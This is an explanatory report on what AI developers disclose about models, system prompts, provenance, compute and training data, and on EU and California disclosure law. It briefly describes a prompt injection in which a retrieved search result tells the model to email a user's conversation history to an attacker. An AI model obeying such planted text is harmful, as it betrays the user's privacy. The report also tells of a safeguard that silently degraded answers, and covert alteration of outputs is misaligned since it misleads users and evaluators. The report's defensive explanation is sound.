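# What AI developers disclose about model provenance, training data and system prompts, and where it falls short

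## The parts of a deployed AI system and who wants to know about them

AI developers publish documents that describe a trained model and its test results, and others that summarise the data it learned from. A few companies also publish the hidden instructions they give their chatbots. The European Union and California now legally require some of these disclosures. How much a reader learns depends first on which part of a product a document covers, since a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained model and a good deal of other software.

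A deployed AI system often involves more than one organisation. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. A software firm is only a deployer if it sends its customers' questions to Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use a model. Such a firm may know little more about the model than its customers do.

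### One question through a chatbot

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells. Answering this question involves nearly every part of the system.

A deployed AI system is built around a model, which its developer trains in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes two stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it towards outputs that human raters prefer. Training data is whatever the developer feeds into the model at any stage. A base model is an existing model that a developer trains further to make a new one. It can be the developer's own model from the first stage or another company's open-weight model, meaning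 one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A model's provenance consists of its base model, its training data and any other models whose outputs it learned from.

The first stage of training mostly determines whether the chatbot can explain what CCR8 does, while later training has more influence on whether it will answer a more delicate follow-up. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. The user sees little more than the model's name in a menu, and even a careful reading of the documentation may not reveal more. *OpenAI*, a scoring sheet on GPT-4 from the Stanford research centre CRFM, quotes the company's technical report, which cited competition and safety and gave "no further details" on how OpenAI had built the dataset.

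The deployer's software puts a system prompt before the researcher's question, and this text instructs the model for the whole conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) sets out the order of precedence a model should apply: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. If a system prompt forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Most providers keep the system prompt confidential and instruct the model not to reveal it. Anthropic is a partial exception and publishes a core prompt for its Claude apps. A published prompt can differ from the running prompt, which is the full text the model receives in use.

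The running prompt usually includes tool definitions, which list the functions the model can call and specify how to call them. A short example in the paper by Neumann and colleagues gives the model a browser and the command that starts a search. ChatGPT users see the tool as a menu entry called Search.

With that tool, the chatbot can look up CCR8. Retrieval means fetching documents while answering and giving them to the model as context. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically rewrites the question before sending it to a search partner. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and the next, based on the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". Saved memories and an approximate location can also shape the queries. The user gets citations and, when available, a panel of sources, but OpenAI warns that both results and citations can be incomplete or wrong. Retrieved pages can also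 contain instructions. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a search result contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. This risk is a good reason to give instructions in tool results the lowest priority.

A deployed system also has filters, which are separate programs, often small models, that check inputs or outputs and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, filters check every request to Fable, the company's most capable generally available line, and everything else the model reads, including memory, files, connected apps and search results. The filters cover some biology topics, including drug design. The CCR8 question might therefore pass, while a paper that Claude fetched to answer it triggers the filter.

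Model switching means sending a request to a different model from the one the user selected. Claude reruns a blocked biology request on Opus 5, a less capable model. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. OpenAI disclosed less when it began testing switches for sensitive and emotional conversations in September 2025. Its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his weblog. What happens after a filter flags an action can also depend on how the user reaches the model. Notebookcheck reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT asks the user to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API simply stops.

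These surrounding parts can turn one model into two products. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had some of the safeguards lifted. A document about the model alone would apply equally to both products, and a Fable user could not learn from it why a security question went to another model.

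### Who needs the information, and for what

The researcher has to decide whether to rely on the answer or check it elsewhere. A label naming a weaker model helps with that decision, as does a list of sources. It is less clear how many users want the other information. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly said they wanted transparency about system prompts, but what people say they want in a small survey is weak evidence that they would read the prompts if they could.

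A deployer wants to know whether a model suits its product before buying access. Suppose a company plans to sell a research assistant to biologists. Anthropic currently advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development. Automatic fallback is also off by default in its API, so a blocked request returns a stop reason instead of an answer until the customer configures one. A company that missed both facts could ship a product that fails on its main subject.

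Rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyright or similar rights in a work, want to know what went into the training data. A music publisher considering a lawsuit needs grounds for thinking that the data include its lyrics; Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic over databases of song lyrics in 2026. To be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, a news site has to admit OAI-SearchBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages under names that websites can block. Before admitting a crawler, a publisher will want to know whether the developer will use its pages only for search or also for training.

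Researchers who test models must decide whether a result reflects the model they meant to test. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. When a request looked like distillation, the safeguard altered the answer without notice, so a low score from an affected session would have reflected the safeguard rather than the model's ability. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported, and Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible.

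To decide whether a company has met its obligations, a regulator needs dated documents to compare with the company's dated promises. British lawmakers had to make such a comparison when Google was late releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, after public commitments to release such documents. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the case. The article covers that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades large developers on what they disclose.

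### Degrees of disclosure

These people don't all need the same document, and a developer can release information to some of them without releasing it to everyone. Under full public disclosure, anyone can read the material itself, such as the wording of Claude's core system prompt. A public summary only describes the material, as when a developer publishes a paragraph on the types of website in a training set instead of the full list of addresses. Disclosure to customers goes to the deployers who pay for access. A supplier of hospital software, for example, could learn exactly which filters apply to its account while the public learned only that filters exist. Confidential disclosure goes to a regulator or an outside assessor, who may then publish a judgement without the evidence. IBM is the only one of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index that gives outside parties such as auditors access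 to its training data.

The degrees of disclosure differ in who can contradict the developer. Anyone can compare a prompt published in full with the chatbot's behaviour, but only the assessor can check a confidential file, so everyone else has to trust that the assessor is competent and independent. Still, confidential access to a whole dataset may answer more questions than a public summary, particularly for a regulator. Neither is much help to a rightsholder concerned with one book or song unless someone is willing to search the data for that work.

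Releasing a model's weights does not fit anywhere on this scale. It lets outsiders run and study the model, but it does not document the training data or the product around the model. Stanford HAI found that developers of open-weight models disclose more than others on average, but that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, disclose little.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

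Most public summaries derive from two 2018 proposals. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper gives dataset makers a list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and whether the people in it consented. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, October 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model. The record would cover intended uses and give test results separately for different groups of people, partly because commercial face recognition had failed far more often on darker-skinned women. Each paper has more than 2,000 citations, and the model-sharing platform Hugging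 Face adopted model cards, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

Some of today's gaps in disclosure were there from the start. The model card template has a section on training data but notes that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice". Mitchell and colleagues listed their intended readers, from practitioners and policymakers to people affected by a model who might seek a remedy. Gebru and colleagues also included people whose data is in a dataset. Neither list mentions copyright owners.

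Model cards also didn't cover anything outside the model. Meta addressed this in February 2022 with a pilot system card for how Instagram ranks posts. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta pointed out that the same image classifier can be used to remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, a difference that a card about the classifier misses. OpenAI cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration for its GPT-4 card, which included use policies, access controls and monitoring as parts of the system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) described the parts around an image generator: filters on prompts, lists of blocked words, a step in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's request, and filters on the finished images. The main use of system cards has shifted since Meta's pilot. Meta wrote for ordinary users who wondered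 how their feed worked, while much of the GPT-4 card concerns dangerous capabilities and what testers found.

### Is it complete, is it current, and can an outsider check it?

A disclosure can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is accurate, so it helps to ask these questions about each disclosure separately.

A disclosure is complete if it covers the whole of a part as the user encounters it. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic acknowledges that chats with search turned on use other versions, which are not public, so the published prompt is not the one in use when the researcher asks Claude to look up the latest CCR8 trials. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 gave him detailed rules for a tool that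 ends abusive conversations. The published prompt does not mention this tool, and the model attributed the rules to blocks of text that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is unreliable evidence, but here it agrees with Anthropic's account.

Keeping disclosures current is hard because the parts of a system change at different speeds. A new base model takes months, whereas a deployer can edit a system prompt in minutes; xAI revised the Grok chatbot's prompt several times in a single week of July 2025. Filters change nearly as easily. In June 2026 Anthropic said that suspected distillation requests to Fable 5 would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. That announcement was out of date by the autumn, when Anthropic's help pages, including *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, described attempts to extract a model's reasoning as distillation and said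 that the filters block them without switching to another model. A dated change log helps readers track such changes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and the card's log shows that the company rewrote parts of the alignment section six days later, partly to expand on the limits of its tests.

The last question is the hardest to answer, and the early proposals did not try. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains. Much of what a chatbot displays about itself is not proof either. If ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, or Claude labels an answer as the work of Opus 5, the evidence comes from the company whose conduct is in question. Outsiders can check more when they have something to compare. Willison keeps dated copies of Claude's published prompts and can show which sentences Anthropic added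 or dropped between versions, but he cannot use them to check whether the published text matches the running prompt. A similar check on training data would require the data, or a description good enough to rebuild it, and in the 2025 index only IBM provided that.

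## Stating which model is running and what it was built from

A model's name is the one disclosure that every user sees, and it rarely identifies the model. A full statement of identity would give:

- the developer, and the deployer if another company sells the product
- the exact version, with a number or date that changes whenever the model does
- the base model, with its own version
- any other models whose outputs the developer trained on
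- training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in all stages of training
- changes since release, with dates

A model's name doesn't always identify the version. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model under the same name, so an undated test result for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could belong to either. Users came to call the newer one 3.6. The base model matters too, because it can bring licence terms, habits and flaws that the new developer did not choose. Training compute matters because it determines whether some laws apply to a model.

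Large developers put their own name and a version name on their models, but many disclose little else. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic model information, which covers size, architecture, components, and types of input and output, according to Stanford CRFM. The graders had made the criteria stricter that year, so a company could presumably score zero even if it withheld only the model's size. Developers that mainly sell to other businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the rest for disclosing how they build their models, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they sign.

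Disclosure has been uneven in the year since the index was published. OpenAI dates the changes to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, for its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve and a loose upper bound on compute. It is harder to find out from developers' own documents which base model they started from and whether they used other models' outputs. People other than the developers revealed some of the best-known cases.

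### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and credited the model's performance to continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, but the announcement did not mention another company's model.

A developer named Fynn So inspected Cursor's API requests and found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date. The string identified the model better than the launch announcement did. Cursor confirmed the base model after users pressed for an explanation, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said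 that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute and Cursor's own work for the rest.

Robinson's figure for the share of compute is useful, but it doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability came from Moonshot. The base model's training supplied the general knowledge of language and code that Cursor's training built on. The figure also doesn't show customers worried about flaws in Kimi K2.5 which of those flaws remain in Composer 2.

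Moonshot's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. The threshold is 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor had a little over a million daily users, so it would have met the threshold only through revenue. The company was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, so it very likely earned more than $20 million a month. If it did, and the two companies had not agreed on other terms, the licence required Cursor to display the name, which did not appear in the launch announcement.

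Cursor was more open about the origins of its next release, Composer 2.5, which came out in May. It built the model on the same base, which was public by then. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor had already described its recipe for Composer 2 in a paper but had not disclosed the data for Composer 2.5's further training.

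### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

Outsiders identified Composer 2 because Cursor had left a recognisable name in its traffic, which a company can easily change. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, made a similar point about open-weight models in general in a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They wrote that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, and that nobody has to disclose the model's origin in those products. They also found that American firms already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

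The committees asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day between guests, hosts and the company. Providers based in the United States host the models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A fair disclosure would have to state separately where a model came from and where it runs, because a customer who reads only that Airbnb uses a Chinese model could easily conclude that private messages go to China.

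The report is advocacy. The House Select Committee on China announced it under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. But its evidence that firms use these models comes from the firms themselves, and its point about tracing them would apply equally to a renamed American model.

The chairs also cite federal findings that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models and copy their abilities. If these findings are right, an American company that builds on a Chinese model may be using a partial copy of another American company's model, and naming the base model would not reveal this. Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, so when a deployer names Alibaba's Qwen as its base, users still lack whatever information Alibaba has not disclosed.

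Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components). The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. In November, Trump administration officials discussed a narrower plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to post their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

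This would be an odd disclosure rule, because a company that built its product on Meta's Llama would not have to post anything, even if it had never told its customers. Officials also intended the notice to discourage companies from using Chinese models, which gives a company more reason to drop or hide a base model than to document it well. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Phasing them out might satisfy the chairs without telling users any more about what replaced Kimi.

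### Anthropic's compute figures

Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders estimate it, and their estimates for Anthropic had been too high. On 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to an OpenAI proposal that labs use pretraining loss to help pace AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the company stated in the post that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including models that had advanced the frontier.

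Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He conceded that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it. A legislator who trusted the outside estimates would have wrongly believed that a 10²⁶ threshold covered models that fell below it.

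One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he halved his estimate of the undisclosed amount of hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. That change led him to cut his guess at the number of parameters active at any one time from 650 billion to 450 billion.

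Nesov still has to guess which models Anthropic meant, because it gave an upper bound for "most" of them without naming any or giving a figure for a particular model. He thinks that Fable and Mythos probably exceeded 10²⁶ while several Opus models did not. The disclosure also came in December, for models that Anthropic had been releasing all year. An earlier correction was made public even more casually. In March 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added the message to an article he had already published, and Willison reposted it.

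The user who began the LessWrong thread worried about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train frontier models with less compute than the drafters assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which the new figure doesn't show.

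Anthropic's loss curve shows nearly identical pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. The three may share one base model that Anthropic trained further in different ways, but separate training runs of similar quality could also produce this pattern.

It is easier to estimate compute for Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

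6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

If this was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, as Robinson's statement implies, training the whole model took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This estimate is rough and probably low, since it leaves out any other training that Moonshot did. It would still put Composer 2 above the threshold Anthropic now recommends and far below 10²⁶. Anyone can redo the calculation with better inputs, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include enough information to do the same for any single Claude model.

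### Testing which model an API runs

Companies that rent out open-weight models can cut their running costs by quantizing them, which means storing their parameters at lower precision, but this changes the models' answers somewhat. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine such providers and found that only two disclosed an optimisation that could alter the output. Fireworks AI mentioned caching, and Together AI mentioned quantization.

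The three researchers sent the same prompts to a provider's API and to a reference copy that they ran themselves from Meta's published weights. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two answers from one model usually differ. The test measures whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z\neq z'\in D_P}k(z,z')+\sum_{z\neq z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z\in D_P}\sum_{z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')$$

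Here *D_P* is the set of *N* reference answers and *D_Q* the set of *N* answers from the API. The function *k* measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their characters match, and is zero if the answers respond to different prompts. The terms in square brackets add up similarity within each set, and the last term adds up similarity between the sets. If both sources run the same model, these amounts roughly cancel and the result is close to zero. If the models differ, the sets are less alike and the result is larger.

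To decide how large an MMD is suspicious, the auditor can then run a permutation test, which pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of *N* and computes the MMD again. Shuffling breaks any link between an answer and its source, so many repetitions give the range of values that chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. If it falls below a level chosen in advance, often 0.05, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. Gao and colleagues mostly used a variant that draws fresh samples from the reference model instead of shuffling, which needs more answers but can detect more differences.

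Suppose an auditor asks the reference model and the API four times each for a three-digit number. The reference model answers 427, 427, 427 and 731, and the API answers 427, 731, 731 and 731. Each pair of answers scores one point for every position where the digits match, so two identical answers score 3, and 427 and 731 score 0. Within each set, 6 of the 12 ordered pairs are identical and their scores sum to 18, so the first part of the formula is (18 + 18) / 12 = 3. Across the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs are identical, so the second part is 2 × 18 / 16 = 2.25. The MMD is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75.

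Eight answers can form two sets of four in only 70 ways, so the auditor can check every division instead of shuffling at random:

| Number of 427s in the first set | Ways to divide the answers | MMD |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 36 | −1.00 |

Of the 70 divisions, 34 give an MMD of 0.75 or more, so the p-value is 0.49 and the auditor has no grounds to accuse anyone. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the MMD is 1.38 and the p-value falls to about 0.004. The larger sample makes chance a poor explanation, although the two sources look no more different than before.

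### Results and error rates

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where various providers served one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Most of the audits cost well under a dollar each.

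When the researchers compared a model with itself at the 0.05 significance level, the test wrongly reported a difference 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. For the commercial audit, they used a stricter level of 0.01, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats rejected it.

The test misses altered models more often than it flags unaltered ones, and its detection rate varies considerably between models. With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, it caught a 4-bit quantized version of Llama-3 8B 93% of the time and an 8-bit version 79% of the time. It caught an 8-bit version of the newer Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Even in a harder setting that compared characters instead of tokens, the test caught every swap between unrelated models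 and about three quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

More recent methods get more evidence from each answer. *DiFR*, a November 2025 paper on verifying the output of AI providers, describes a rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues proposed earlier that year. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local reference model, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the others by how expected it is. If the models match, the API's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. If the API's answers cluster at one end, something has changed. The auditor still sets the false alarm rate, but needs access to the reference model's internal scores, whereas Gao's test needs only text.

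Both of these methods compare overall patterns of answers. *DiFR* (2025) instead uses a shared random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. An auditor who knows the seed can check an individual answer more strictly, because far fewer answers are then consistent with the model the provider named. This requires the provider's cooperation, as do cryptographic proofs of correct computation, which have been far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which one proof took 41 minutes for a small image model.

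### What a test of identity cannot show

A failed test shows that something differs from the reference, but not why. Quantization, a watermark, a changed temperature setting (which controls randomness) or a system prompt added by the provider could each cause a failure. A product that switches between models would give the auditor a mixture of their answers. A failure also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and differences in accuracy.

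A pass is evidence only about the prompts the auditor used and the days on which the auditor used them. Gao's measure can also miss differences between models, because it compares how often each character appears at each position and ignores which characters appear together. Suppose one model answers 427 or 731 with equal probability, and another answers 421 or 737 with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but both produce the same digits at each position with the same frequency, so the expected MMD is exactly zero.

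Closed models such as Claude and GPT are harder to check because outsiders have no weights to run as a reference. They can save answers from the API and compare them with later ones. This can reveal changes missing from the developer's change log, but it can't establish that the first answers came from the model the developer named.

A test of equality can report a difference between two models even when one was built directly from the other as its base model. The test would very probably have told Composer 2 apart from Kimi K2.5, because Cursor had trained the model so much further. Gao and colleagues found that the test detected even a single light round of fine-tuning, 42 training steps, more than half the time.

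The size of the difference between two models might help show whether they are related, since models from the same family should be closer to each other. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, members of the same family mostly did cluster together, though some generations of GPT were far apart. But Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so a Llama model with altered output could look unrelated if judged by distance alone. Similarity can also mislead, because a model trained on another's outputs may come to resemble it without sharing any of its parameters. The experiment did not test claims that one model was built from another, so it provides no error rate for an accusation like the one against Cursor.

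Access to weights would make the comparison much easier. Further training usually starts from the base model's parameters and changes many of them only slightly, so an outsider with both models' weights can check how closely they match. Cursor offered Composer 2 as a service, so its users could examine only its answers and network traffic.

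## Preparing a training data summary under EU and California law

Outsiders can test a model by prompting it, but they depend mostly on the developer's description to learn about its training data. The European Union has required developers to publish such a description since August 2025, and California since January 2026. The EU prescribes a form with fixed fields, while California lists twelve topics and leaves the format open. A company that offers the same model in both places has to comply with both laws, and a document that satisfies one can omit information the other requires.

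### Which developers the EU duty covers

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 30 times the threshold, so the duty extends well beyond the few companies with the largest models.

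The summary requirement also applies to developers who release models under free and open-source licences, and all developers must use the Commission's template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers who have put a model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish the summary by the day of release. For models already on the market before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Developers of these older models may leave out information that they cannot recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, but they must state and justify the gap.

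### Filling in the template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, provides the form and explains the reasoning behind it. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It does not have to cover documents that a model fetches through retrieval, such as pages from a news site that a chatbot only quotes in search results, unless the model also learns from them.

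The general information comes first. The developer gives its name and contact details, the exact model version, the date of release in the EU and, if it modified an existing general-purpose model, the name of that model. These fields would supply much of a full statement of identity, though not training compute. The developer then ticks a box for the amount of each type of data, measured after cleaning:

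| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its lower end. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month of the most recent data.

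The next part covers the data sources. A public dataset is a collection that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that it used. A general description is enough for smaller datasets. Snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, count as public datasets, so a developer who trains on them can link to the archive without listing any of the websites in it. A developer who crawls the same sites itself has to list some of them.

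Private datasets need less detail. A developer that has licensed material from rightsholders says so and ticks the type of data, but it can omit the rightsholders' names and the amount. For other private data, such as a collection from a data broker, it names the main datasets only if they are already publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms.

The fields on crawling are the most demanding. The developer names its crawlers and gives their purposes and the months in which they collected data. It explains how they treat paywalls, captchas and robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. It also describes the types of website crawled and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. After a crawl of 100,000 domains, a small company would list 1,000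 and a large one 10,000.

Each entry in this list is a domain name, such as example.com. If a platform hosts thousands of blogs under one domain, they share one entry, so a blogger can't tell from the list whether the developer used a particular blog. For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a given site.

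The developer answers two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether it trained on people's conversations with its models, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as an email service. If either answer is yes, it describes the products and the type of data in general terms. It does not have to give the number of users or the share of conversations.

Synthetic data here means material that another AI model produced for training, including through distillation. Using a model merely to clean or label existing data doesn't count. The developer has to name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to produce synthetic data. It describes other models, including its own unreleased ones, more generally. This field is relevant to the federal findings about Chinese developers that the House chairs cited in November. If a developer had trained on a rival's outputs and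 offered the resulting model in the EU, it would have to name the rival's model to complete the summary honestly.

A last field on sources takes in whatever is left, such as scanned books or answers that the developer paid people to write.

The final part covers data processing. EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The developer describes how it identifies and respects opt-outs, including the technical protocols it follows. It also states whether it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It then describes in general terms how it excluded illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works.

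### Modified models and updates

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that changes another developer's model substantially enough can become the developer of a new model. Its training data summary must then name the original model but only describe the data the company added. Cursor launched Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, after the duty to publish a summary had begun. Cursor's own training accounted for most of the compute, so it seems likely that Cursor became the developer of a new general-purpose model. If it did, and European customers could use the model, Cursor should have named Kimi K2.5 in a public summary on launch day. Readers would still have needed a summary from Moonshot to learn about the data used to train Kimi K2.5.

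A developer that trains its own model on additional data has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary. The form has a version number, a date and links to earlier versions, so readers can see what changed.

### California's twelve topics

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, fits on three pages. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers:

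1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers rather than individuals
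9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law reaches further than the EU duty because it sets no compute threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that it covers individuals and government agencies as well as companies. Small companies have the same obligations as large ones. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, so the developer of a chatbot released that year had to post documentation by 1 January 2026, nineteen months before the EU's deadline for older models. Developers must also post documentation before each substantial modification, including fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does.

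AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and national security or defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

AB 2013 defines training unusually broadly, to include testing and validation, so a developer has to consider the data it used to test a model, which the EU form leaves out. But a company that fine-tunes another developer's model only has to document the data it used itself, and the law's twelve topics do not include the base model. Cursor could apparently have complied without mentioning Moonshot.

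| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
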